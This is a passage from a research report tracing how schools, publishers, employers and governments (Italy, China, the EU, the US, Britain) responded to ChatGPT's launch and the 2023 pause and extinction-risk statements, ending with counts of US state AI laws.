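A defender of iterative deployment could count the launch as a success because it made the public aware of AI while chatbots were still weak and unreliable. But then the strategy would have worked by startling people, which Altman said he wanted to avoid.

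If OpenAI had wanted to avoid surprise, it could have limited access to ChatGPT at first, as it had with GPT-3. This might have spread the reaction over several months. It might also have made people more curious, and early users could still have shared screenshots with those who had no access.

Later releases may have seemed smaller because the public already had access. Ho and colleagues estimate that models improved by about 1 unit on their scale from GPT-4 to GPT-5, compared with 0.6 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet they note that the later jump impressed many people less. They suggest this could be because OpenAI had released more notable models in between, such as GPT-4o and o3, or because their estimate for GPT-3 is wrong. They have no survey data on how impressed people were.

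## What schools, publishers and employers did after ChatGPT

A school district or a company can change its rules with a memo, so organisations show more clearly than legislatures how fast people respond to a shock. Some well-known organisations acted within days or weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Most others took far longer, and several that acted early soon reversed their decisions.

### The first six months

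Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, had banned answers written with ChatGPT by 6 December 2022, six days after the launch (Willison, 2022). In a notice quoted in Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT*, the moderators said these answers were often wrong but looked good and were "very easy to produce". They called the policy temporary.

Los Angeles's school district blocked ChatGPT the same month, and New York City's education department confirmed on 3 January 2023 that it had too. The department cited "negative impacts on student learning" and concerns about safety and accuracy, according to *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* (2023), from the education news outlet Chalkbeat. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed.

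New York's ban on ChatGPT was only partial. Students could still use it on their own devices and connections, and schools could ask the education department for access. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, David Banks, then the city's schools chancellor, wrote that YouTube, Netflix and Roblox were on the same restricted list, and that the decision had led to more than 1,000 news articles.

Scientific publishers worried about authorship. On 24 January 2023, *Nature* announced that it would not accept an AI program as an author, because authors must take responsibility for their work. It also required researchers who used one to disclose it. Two days later, *Science* went further, banning any text from ChatGPT and treating violations as scientific misconduct.

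Employers mostly worried about confidential information. In February JPMorgan Chase restricted its staff's use of ChatGPT, and several other large banks had similar limits. JPMorgan was largely applying its usual controls on outside software, which predated ChatGPT. Samsung's chip division had allowed ChatGPT, and engineers then pasted confidential source code into it. Samsung banned such tools on its devices around the start of May, more in response to this leak than to ChatGPT's launch.

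Three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, *The New York Times* reported that Google's managers saw a threat to their search business and had declared a "code red". They sped up work on AI products, while some other organisations became more cautious in response to the same shock.

| Organisation | First measure | Time after launch | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | Ban on ChatGPT answers | 6 days | Became standing policy |
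| Google | "Code red" | 3 weeks | Announced a rival chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 |
| Los Angeles schools | Block | Within 5 weeks | Later let older students use approved tools |
| New York City schools | Block | 5 weeks | Reversed in May 2023 |
| *Nature* | No AI authors; disclosure of AI use | 8 weeks | Kept the rule |
| *Science* | No AI authors or AI text | 8 weeks | Allowed disclosed AI text from November 2023 |
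| JPMorgan Chase | Restrictions on staff use | 12 weeks | Gave staff its own AI assistant in 2024 |
| Samsung | Ban on company devices | 5 months | Announced its own AI model in November 2023 |

Half of the table fits reasonably well with the idea that a shock leads to quick rules that organisations soon reverse, but Stack Overflow and *Nature* do not. Stack Overflow's "temporary" ban had become a standing policy by May 2024, according to the blog post *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership*.

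Some rules may have lasted because the problems that prompted them did. ChatGPT's answers remained easier to post than to check, and a program still could not take responsibility for a scientific paper. The banks' main problem was easier to solve, because a private version of the same technology could keep their data inside the company. A sample of eight well-known organisations is too small to test this explanation properly.

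Some evidence suggests that Stack Overflow's ban had an effect. *Unraveling the Impact*, a study in an information systems journal, compared changes on the site with changes on Reddit over the same period to cancel out trends common to both. It found that Stack Overflow's users wrote answers differently after the ban. Few of the other early rules have been tested this way.

### How typical the early movers were

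Surveys from 2023 show that most organisations had no formal rules on generative AI. In May, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, surveyed more than 450 schools and universities and found that fewer than 10% had a policy or formal guidance (13% of universities and 7% of schools). About 40% of respondents whose institutions had guidance said it was only oral. UNESCO drew its respondents from its own networks, so these figures are not a reliable global estimate.

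Bans were also uncommon at universities. Xiao, Chen and Bao (2023) examined 500 leading universities and found that fewer than a third had a policy on ChatGPT. Of those that did, about two-thirds accepted its use in teaching and learning, more than twice the number that banned it. McDonald and colleagues (2024) studied documents from 116 American research universities and found that 63% of the universities encouraged the use of generative AI and 41% gave detailed guidance for classrooms.

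Ganjavi and colleagues (2024), in the *BMJ*, checked the instructions that the 100 largest academic publishers and 100 highly ranked journals gave to authors. In May 2023, 17% of the publishers and 70% of the journals had guidance on generative AI. By October, the figures were 24% and 87%. Fifteen of the 24 publishers with guidance were among the 25 largest, so looking only at the largest publishers would have greatly overstated how common guidance was.

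Among those with AI guidance in October, 96% of publishers and 98% of journals refused to accept AI as an author. Editors probably found this rule easy to adopt because committees that set ethical standards for journals had taken the same position earlier that year, while schools had no comparable rule to copy.

### The slow spread of school policy

*Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* describes a survey of a nationally representative sample of 231 US school districts by RAND, an American research organisation, in autumn 2023. Only 5% had adopted an AI policy for students, and 31% were developing one, according to CSBA's *Teachers slow to embrace AI*. This was nearly a year after ChatGPT's launch and several months after New York had reversed its block.

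Training for teachers spread faster. Education Week (2025) reported that the share of districts that had provided it rose from 23% in autumn 2023 to 48% a year later. If districts followed their plans, the share would reach nearly three-quarters by autumn 2025. RAND surveyed about 200 districts for the first figure and 300 for the second. If these were simple random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the 25-point rise would be roughly 17 to 33 points. The true interval is probably wider because RAND weighted the answers, but chance is very unlikely to explain the increase.

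A rise of about 25 points a year looks like gradual adaptation, but it could also come from institutions responding to a single shock at different speeds, just as some laws take longer to draft than others.

In autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers on AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty ones, according to K-12 Dive. *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals*, by Kaufman, Woo and colleagues, reports a similar gap in guidance. In its RAND survey for the 2023–24 school year, 25% of principals in the richest schools reported having some guidance on AI, compared with 13% in the poorest. News of ChatGPT reached rich and poor districts at about the same time, so the gap probably reflects staff and money more than awareness. More time between AI releases would help poor districts only if they had the staff to use that time.

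Some officials were also waiting for the technology to settle. A school technology coach told Education Week (2025) that there was "a fear of doing it 'wrong'" or of setting a precedent that might need revision. This complicates the case for iterative deployment, because frequent small releases give officials more chances to learn but also a reason to keep putting off rules that the next release might make obsolete.

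Meanwhile, many students and teachers were using AI without guidance from their schools. RAND's 2025 findings came from eight national surveys with more than 16,000 respondents, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025). AI use had grown by more than 15 percentage points within one to two years, eSchool News reported in *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* (2026). But only 35% of district leaders said they trained students to use AI, and 19% of students said their teachers had given them guidance. In 2026, more than half of teachers in an NPR/Ipsos poll said their school had given them no guidance on handling AI, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

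A written AI policy may settle very little. EdSurge's *The National AI Policy Landscape in K–12 Education* analyzed district and school policies and found that the largest group, 44.3%, allowed students to use AI only when a teacher explicitly permitted it. These policies leave the hard decision to each teacher, but a count of policies would still include them.

### New York and Los Angeles change course again

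Banks announced New York's reversal on 18 May 2023, 135 days after the department had confirmed the block. He dismissed the "knee-jerk fear" of the first response and wrote that officials had since consulted technology companies and teachers who already used AI in class. Klein reported in *180 Degree Turn* (2023) that the city announced an AI Policy Lab in October. In September 2024 Banks told an audience that AI could "revolutionize how we function as a school system", according to Chalkbeat's *AI’s new role in NYC schools?* (2024).

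New York City Public Schools (2026) released the first version of its citywide guidance on 24 March 2026, more than three years after the block. Chalkbeat reported that some schools had written their own rules while they waited. The guidance used a traffic-light system to sort uses of AI by risk and rated most student use yellow, which left the decision to teachers.

Parents and educators objected strongly. The department had received more than 6,000 comments by 8 May, 48% from educators and 42% from parents, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026). Samuels, chancellor since January, admitted later in May that "we missed the mark". In June, 29 of the 51 City Council members signed a letter criticising the guidance. They also asked for a pause, according to GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026). The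 department then postponed the final guidance, and in July Samuels asked schools to stop buying software until it was ready, as Chalkbeat reported in *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026).

On 2 September the city announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI tools for students up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. It affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of those in the school system. High schools may run a few limited pilots, and students who need AI tools because of a disability or because they are learning English are exempt.

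Los Angeles had also loosened its rules after 2022. By the previous school year, students aged 13 or over could use approved tools after completing lessons on responsible technology use, according to Sunil (2026), in *Los Angeles school district restricts generative AI access for all students*. In June 2026 the school board voted to limit screen time. Administrators, acting on their own authority, then barred all students from using generative AI on district devices. Board members learned of the ban only at a committee meeting on 2 September, according to Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*.

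### What prompted the new restrictions

No product launch explains these decisions. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, eight weeks after Samuels had promised stricter rules, so the disclosure could not have started New York's shift. The breach may have added to general unease, but objections at public meetings were mostly about learning, privacy and distrust of technology companies.

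Parents' campaigning is a better explanation. Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, wrote that "parents forced this". He works for BetaNYC, a civic group with its own views on the policy, but Samuels also credited feedback from families with changing his mind. In many places the campaign began with other technologies. Parents who had won school phone bans turned next to school-issued laptops and tablets, according to Spotlight PA (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Los Angeles schools take the lead in issuing classroom screen time limits* reported that the parents' group Schools Beyond Screens had about 2,000 members and had pressed the Los Angeles board for months. The AI moratorium there grew out of a policy on screens.

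Politics had changed too. Klein (2026) noted in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* that New York's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had promised to protect consumers. Seven states, both Republican and Democratic, had recently passed laws on devices and digital tools in classrooms. In Kingdon's terms, the campaigners already had a solution, and the politics had become favourable.

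The March guidance also seems to have acted as a trigger. Parents' complaints about AI had no single target until the guidance gave them a document to oppose and 45 days to comment on it. This resembles Jones and Baumgartner's simulation, in which pressure builds up and is then released in sudden bursts. Kyle DeAngelis, a Harlem teacher in the campaign, described both parts of this pattern in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). He was surprised by how quickly the movement had grown, but thought it reflected what parents and teachers were seeing in their schools.

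Two huge districts announced restrictions within hours of each other on 2 September, but this does not necessarily mean that they were responding to the same event or that one was imitating the other. Los Angeles's rule was already in place when the board heard about it, and both districts were setting policy for a new school year. The school calendar bunches decisions much as the end of a legislative session does.

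New York's history is also evidence against the idea that slowly made policy lasts. The March guidance took more than three years to appear, but its approach to younger students lasted only 162 days, less than a month longer than the 2023 block. The rules for teachers have lasted longer, and staff may still use AI to plan lessons but not to grade work.

The 2026 policy shows some learning. In 2023 the department put one website on a restricted list, whereas it now sets different rules by age and limits the pilots to a few minutes or one lesson a week. Jean-Claude Brizard, head of the education nonprofit Digital Promise, nevertheless told Klein that the moratorium felt like a "knee-jerk reaction", nearly the phrase Banks had used about the block. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that city officials had admitted to having little hard data on how much AI schools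 were using. The department's software review still covers only privacy and security, though New York City Public Schools promises in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* to add effectiveness in teaching. An advisory group is due to recommend longer-term rules in April 2027.

It is unclear how well either district can enforce its policy. New York's list of 38 barred products includes a chatbot the department built itself, and some companies dispute their place on the list, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026). Google's search engine now shows AI-written summaries by default, and Los Angeles has told students not to interact with them. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, says in Klein's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) that turning off generative AI for whole schools may be impossible. Los Angeles's moratorium covers only devices the district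 owns, and in September the district still had no policy for students' own devices. New York's 2023 block did not cover students' own devices either.

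## What governments did after ChatGPT and the 2023 extinction-risk statements

Governments mostly responded to ChatGPT more slowly than the quickest schools and publishers, but they left better evidence of their reasons, because they usually had to publish drafts and name the laws they were relying on. These documents show that the launch mattered a great deal in 2023, and that several governments were building on work they had begun before it.

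### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Two public warnings about AI came out during the same months. The first, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It was dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4 and 112 days after ChatGPT's launch. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It also proposed new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on AI content, outside audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

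More than 1,100 people had signed the open letter by 29 March, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Fortune, 2023). The total later passed 31,000. The signatories wanted a pause partly to "give society a chance to adapt", which is also OpenAI's reason for releasing models gradually. They evidently thought the gradual releases did not provide enough time. No leading laboratory announced a pause.

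The second warning, on 30 May, was a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, but nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

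The extinction statement did not call for any particular law. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted to "open up discussion". *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing it, expressed hope that it would bring the subject further into the "overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss respectably. Unlike the pause letter, which can fairly be judged by whether anyone paused, the statement is fairly judged by whether politicians began to talk about extinction.

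### How long each government took

| Measure | Date | Days after ChatGPT's launch | What it built on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order against ChatGPT | 30 March 2023 | 120 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation |
| China's draft rules on generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 132 | Rules signed in November 2022 |
| China's final rules | 13 July 2023 | 225 | The April draft |
| US companies' voluntary commitments | 21 July 2023 | 233 | No legal powers needed |
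| US executive order on AI | 30 October 2023 | 334 | Presidential powers, including a 1950 law |
| UK AI Safety Institute | 2 November 2023 | 337 | A taskforce announced in April 2023 |
| Political deal on the EU AI Act | 8 December 2023 | 373 | A proposal from April 2021 |

China's draft is dated 132 days after ChatGPT's release. The figure of about 170 days that has circulated for the draft may instead refer to 23 May 2023, day 174, when China's internet regulator approved the final text at an internal meeting. The rules took effect on day 258. Like China's draft, the EU's deal was not yet an adopted measure, and the AI Act entered into force only on 1 August 2024, day 610.

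The fastest governments used powers they already had. The EU had started work on its AI law long before ChatGPT launched but finished last, because the European Parliament and the member states had to agree on new legislation. The number of days a government took to act therefore depends partly on the legal route it used, and is a poor guide to how alarmed it was.

### Italy: an old law and a data leak

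Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) traces the inquiry to press reports about a bug, not to the pause letter, which Fortune had reported on one day before the order. On 20 March, the bug had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI confirmed that names, email addresses and some payment card details might also have been visible.

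Italy acted 120 days after ChatGPT's launch but only ten days after the leak. The order dealt mostly with other problems. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training its models on it, produced inaccurate information about people and did not check users' ages. The authority could have raised most of these objections in December. The leak gave it a reason to investigate, much as thalidomide gave Senator Kefauver a chance to pass a drug law he had wanted for other reasons.

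The authority's president issued the order alone as an emergency measure, and his colleagues ratified it nine days later. On 11 April they offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met seven conditions by the end of the month, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The conditions included a clearer privacy notice, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had complied, and the authority let the service return, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

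Two further demands took longer. The authority wanted OpenAI to run a public information campaign and to get its content approved first. OpenAI placed notices in newspapers without the authority's agreement, and the authority objected strongly. OpenAI did not choose a company to verify users' ages until September. None of the authority's demands concerned extinction or the power of future models.

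### China: a rule overtaken in five days

China comes closest to the gradual adaptation that OpenAI hoped for. Its regulators had already issued rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online, and on "deep synthesis", a term for AI-generated content that covered most of what people now call generative AI. According to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), regulators published a draft of the deep synthesis rules in January 2022, signed the final version on 25 November, five days before ChatGPT's launch, and put it into force in January 2023.

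The new rules were soon inadequate. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) explains that officials had written them mainly with deepfakes in mind. Labels are less useful on text than on a fake video, and the rules did not cover services that worked offline. Regulators published another draft in April 2023. Sheehan attributes it to ChatGPT and the public interest that followed, but notes that it covered "almost the exact same ground" as the November rules.

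ChatGPT probably determined when China wrote its generative AI rules and why they focused more on text and training data, but much of what they required came from older rules. In DigiChina's English translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), Article 6 sent companies to existing procedures for security assessments and for registering algorithms. Article 16 required them to label images and videos under the deep synthesis rules.

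Officials had also learned from using that machinery. When they first met companies to discuss the algorithm registry, they reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that the companies had to explain it with metaphors. Sheehan calls China's approach iterative, because regulators issue a new rule whenever they find the last one insufficient. The April draft required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate", which no chatbot could guarantee, and the final version was much less restrictive. Seven agencies released it on 13 July, according to Cooley's *China Issues Measures On Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

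Chinese regulators adapted gradually, but separate public controversies prompted some of their steps. Sheehan's 2024 paper traces the deep synthesis rules to online face-swap videos that had caught the public's attention. In 2020 a magazine article about how apps pushed food delivery workers to take dangerous risks caused an outcry. Within a year, regulators had added protections for such workers to the draft rules on recommendation algorithms.

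### The European Union: a chapter that grew

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. ChatGPT appeared 588 days later, and negotiators reached a political deal 961 days after the proposal. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their use, banning a few uses and setting strict duties for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants. A model that can write poems, computer code or medical advice does not fit easily into such a scheme.

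Member states had been discussing general-purpose AI for months before ChatGPT launched, although some commentators credit ChatGPT with bringing general-purpose models into the act. The negotiating position they agreed on 6 December 2022, six days after the launch, included a section on these models. But the section contained little detail and left the Commission to decide later how the duties would apply.

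ChatGPT helped make rules for general-purpose models a substantial part of the EU's AI Act. In May 2023 the European Parliament's lead committees voted for specific duties on the developers of large models. The final deal required these developers to document their models and adopt a copyright policy. It also required safety testing and incident reporting for models that pose a "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

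The extinction statement came too late to influence the committees' vote, but Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the Parliament in September. Yet in November, even after a year of alarm about AI, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for large models and proposed that companies regulate themselves, partly because they wanted European developers to catch up.

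### The United States: promises, then an order

The US government also had work in progress. In October 2022 the White House had published a non-binding "AI Bill of Rights" about discrimination, privacy and similar harms. The federal standards agency released a guide to managing AI risks in January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT launched. Congress had requested the guide two years earlier, so its timing doesn't show that it was a response to ChatGPT.

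The US government's early response to the new chatbots included a meeting on 4 May 2023 between Vice President Kamala Harris and the heads of four AI companies. On 21 July, seven companies promised, among other things, to test models before release and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Because these promises didn't require a new law, the companies could make them within months, but no regulator could directly enforce them.

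President Joe Biden signed a much longer executive order on 30 October. Its parts on civil rights and privacy continued the work of 2022. A new part used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results. The order addressed the risks that models might help people make biological or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that models might evade human control. The last of these risks is close to the concerns of many who signed the extinction statement. The others also worried security officials who had no particular interest in extinction, so the order's content does not show that the statement influenced it.

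### Britain's turn to frontier risk

Britain changed direction most clearly. On 29 March 2023 the government published an AI policy paper that promised a "pro-innovation" approach, with no new regulator and no immediate law. On 2 November it launched the AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities.

In April the British government announced a £100 million taskforce on large models. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the official summary of the meeting mentioned existential threats. On 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement, he announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety. He read out the extinction statement in his October speech announcing the institute. At the summit in November, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that recognised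 the potential for "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models.

*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) concludes that Britain shifted its approach in response to a perceived crisis, in which people described AI as a threat to humanity. *Between Regulation and Promotion*, by Busch, compares Britain with Germany and puts more weight on institutions. It argues that both governments relied more on past experience of regulation than on a rational weighing of goals. They chose their policies within the limits of their political systems and felt enormous time pressure.

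The two explanations are compatible, because a sense of crisis can explain why Britain acted in 2023 and Britain's institutions can help explain what it did. Britain had left the EU, so it had no part in the AI Act, and a prime minister can host a summit and fund a research body without a new law from Parliament.

Other governments also sought international agreements. Ulnicane's *Governance fix* counts the British summit among the first international initiatives specifically on generative AI, along with reports by the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the Hiroshima process of the G7 (seven large advanced economies). According to EUI's *Frontier AI, power and the public interest*, the officials behind the summit and the Hiroshima process stressed that "frontier AI" was bringing humanity to a historic turning point. But G7 leaders had started the Hiroshima process at a meeting in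 Japan on 20 May, ten days before the extinction statement.

### What politicians talked about

Records of debates can show whether attention to AI jumped even where no measure followed. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses automated text analysis and close reading to examine how speakers presented AI in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly from 2014 to 2024. Discussion of AI rose steeply in all four after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of concerns about ethics and regulation.

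The four legislatures responded differently to the same shock. American politicians emphasised defence, while those in Singapore linked AI to innovation and the workforce. Members of the European Parliament concentrated on ethical governance. Swiss politicians said comparatively little, and mostly about regulation. A simultaneous rise in discussion of AI in all four is good evidence of a common cause, but all four also heard about GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement within the next six months, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of ChatGPT's launch.

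In a smaller study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion articles on AI published between 2000 and October 2023, to see who was warning about which risks. Of 318 articles that mentioned AI, 74 were really about it. Three academics divided these between them and judged whether each article's main argument concerned a short-term risk, such as biased software, a long-term risk, such as human extinction, or no risk.

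| Author's background | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 8 | 14 | 9 | 31 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Industry and academia | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 0 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Politics | 0 | 3 | 9 | 14 |

The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, and articles on short-term risk rose the most. No politician made long-term risk the main argument. Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics led the debate and that politicians were relatively quiet. The published figures add up to the published totals only for academia. The other rows add up to 16, 6, 9 and 12 articles.

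The sample is too small to conclude much from the politicians' silence about extinction. If the 11 articles on long-term risk were a random draw from all 74, there would be about an 8% chance that politicians wrote none of them. A few people also wrote much of the long-term category, including one mathematician who wrote four of the articles. But the results suggest that a debate about extinction can become prominent without a country's politicians joining in. Sweden's politicians also had less reason to propose national laws, because the EU was already writing its own.

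### Did the statements matter separately?

The extinction statement came six months after ChatGPT's launch, during the same surge of attention, so a graph of laws or speeches cannot separate their effects. But Italy's order, China's draft, the British taskforce, the G7 process and the vote in the European Parliament's committees all came before the statement appeared on 30 May, so it cannot have caused them. The pause letter could in principle have influenced most of them, but Italy and China gave other reasons for their actions.

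The content of the measures also suggests what prompted them. Rules about personal data, false information and labelling, such as those in Italy and China, were probably a response to ChatGPT as a product, while Britain's testing of powerful models for catastrophic dangers was more likely a response to the warnings. The warnings therefore seem to have mattered most in Britain, where Sunak also used the extinction statement in his speech. They may also have contributed to the American reporting rule.

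Even in Britain, the extinction statement may have mattered less than the people who signed it. Three of them met Sunak six days before the statement came out, and his government had already acknowledged existential risk by the time it did. He might have held the summit without it. The warnings were also partly a result of the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The pause letter applied to systems more powerful than GPT-4, and far fewer journalists would probably have reported the extinction statement if millions of people had not just tried a chatbot. If ChatGPT's launch made the warnings newsworthy and politicians learned from the warnings what to worry about, it makes little sense to divide the credit between the two.

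Most governments heard the same warnings, but few reorganised their policy around them. Britain had a leading AI laboratory in London and a prime minister looking for an international role. Kingdon thought a policy window needs favourable political conditions like these. The extinction-risk statement seems to have had little immediate effect on the public's everyday worry, so if it influenced policy, it probably did so by persuading officials directly.

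### What survived

Several of these measures did not last. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, 448 days after Biden signed it. Trump's party had promised the repeal during the 2024 campaign. Fading attention is a poor explanation, since AI was still prominent in the news. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, too late to have influenced the decision. Executive orders do not need a vote in Congress, so a president can issue one quickly and the next president can revoke it just as quickly.

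Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for breaking data protection law, but the Tribunale di Roma (2026) suspended the fine in 2025 and annulled it on appeal in March 2026. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summed up the enforcement record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), the court ruled only on jurisdiction, not on whether OpenAI had broken the law. The emergency order of 2023 had more practical effect, because OpenAI changed its service within a month to get back into Italy.

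The new institutes lasted longer than Biden's order but changed their names and emphasis. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart, announced by the Biden administration at the time of the British summit, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Both continued to test advanced models. This fits Peters and Hogwood's finding that organisations tend to outlast the alarm that led to their creation. Testing models does not by itself give an institute authority to intervene. Chatham House argued in 2026 that such institutes should have formal powers to respond in a crisis, with the conditions for using them defined in advance.

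The summits moved away from safety. President Emmanuel Macron renamed the February 2025 Paris meeting the "AI Action Summit", which Neuillé saw as a sign that governments wanted a competitive edge. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration. India called its 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit.

The EU kept its AI law but delayed part of it. The first duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment came into force that postponed them to December 2027 and the duties for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The duties for general-purpose models, which negotiators had expanded after ChatGPT, had applied on schedule since August 2025.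 In this case, the part of the law most shaped by a shock took effect before the part officials had been preparing since 2021.

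## Counting laws and standards: bursts or steady growth

Finding out whether AI laws come in bursts requires counting them across many governments, though the history of a single government can show why it acted. The best counts cover American states, which have passed far more AI laws than Congress has. Legislative activity rose steeply in 2023 and 2024 and has stayed high since. The counts are weaker evidence of what caused the rise, because most begin too late and their totals differ.

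### How many AI laws did states pass?

The *AI Index Report 2026*, published yearly by Stanford University's AI institute HAI, counts 150 AI laws passed by states in 2025, up from fewer than ten in 2020. MultiState, a company that tracks bills for clients, counts 144 in its *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Brennen (2026), who directs a centre at New York University, reports the centre's count of 159 in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026) put the number at roughly 100 in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*.

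The counts for 2024 differ too. MultiState found 99 laws, while Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) found 131.

| Source | State AI laws, 2024 | State AI laws, 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | 131 | 150 | 15% |
| MultiState | 99 | 144 | 45% |
| Brennen | – | 159 | – |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | – | Roughly 100 | – |

Stanford HAI and MultiState disagree about both totals and growth, but the disagreement about growth matters more. In Stanford HAI's figures, the number of laws jumped from 49 in 2023 to 131 in 2024 and then rose much less, which suggests a burst. In MultiState's figures, growth still appears fast in 2025.

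Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Stanford HAI searches state websites and counts a law if its final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". This includes laws that mention AI only in passing and misses laws that regulate algorithms without using that phrase. It may also exaggerate growth, because legislators now have more reason to mention AI in a law about schools or fraud. MultiState selects bills by subject. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* lists subjects that include self-driving cars, facial recognition and budget items for AI education.

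Narrower definitions produce much smaller totals. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) counted 210 bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, compared with MultiState's total of 1,208 for the year. CAID's tracker of state AI legislation (2026) lists 108 AI-related bills in Colorado since 2021, of which 38 have AI as their main subject.

National laws show a different pattern. Stanford HAI's figures for the G20, a group of large economies, add up to 96 AI laws between 2016 and 2025. Eleven of them date from 2025, about the same as the annual average for the previous eight years. The count covers only laws that legislatures passed, so it includes just one from China, although Chinese regulators issued several sets of binding AI rules in the same period. It therefore misses one of the clearest cases of step-by-step adaptation.

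### Growth in MultiState's bill count

MultiState's count of bills that state legislators introduced shows how the same figures can look like either a burst or steady growth.

| Year | Bills | Increase | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Under 200 | – | – |
| 2024 | 634 | More than 434 | More than 217% |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 574 | 91% |
| 2026, to March | 1,561 | 353 | 29% |

The number of bills grew fairly steadily, by several hundred each year, but in percentage terms growth surged in 2024 and then slowed. The growth rate is the better guide if bills multiply by imitation, since each new bill gives other states something to copy, while the raw increase is better if a similar number of legislators take up the subject each year.

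The 2026 figure is hard to compare with the others because it covers only part of the year but may also include bills from 2025, which 23 states let legislators carry over. Early in the year, IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reported at least 240 new bills in addition to "many bills held over". Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) cited another tracker's count of just over 800 bills by 20 March, about half of MultiState's total for the same month.

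In MultiState's count, the number of bills rose by 91% between 2024 and 2025 but the number of laws rose by only 45%, so the share of bills that became law fell from 16% to 12%. This fits the finding by Baumgartner and colleagues that friction increases as an issue moves through the policy process.

### Testing for a break

A statistical test can show whether a series changed at a known date, such as ChatGPT's launch. A common version uses this formula:

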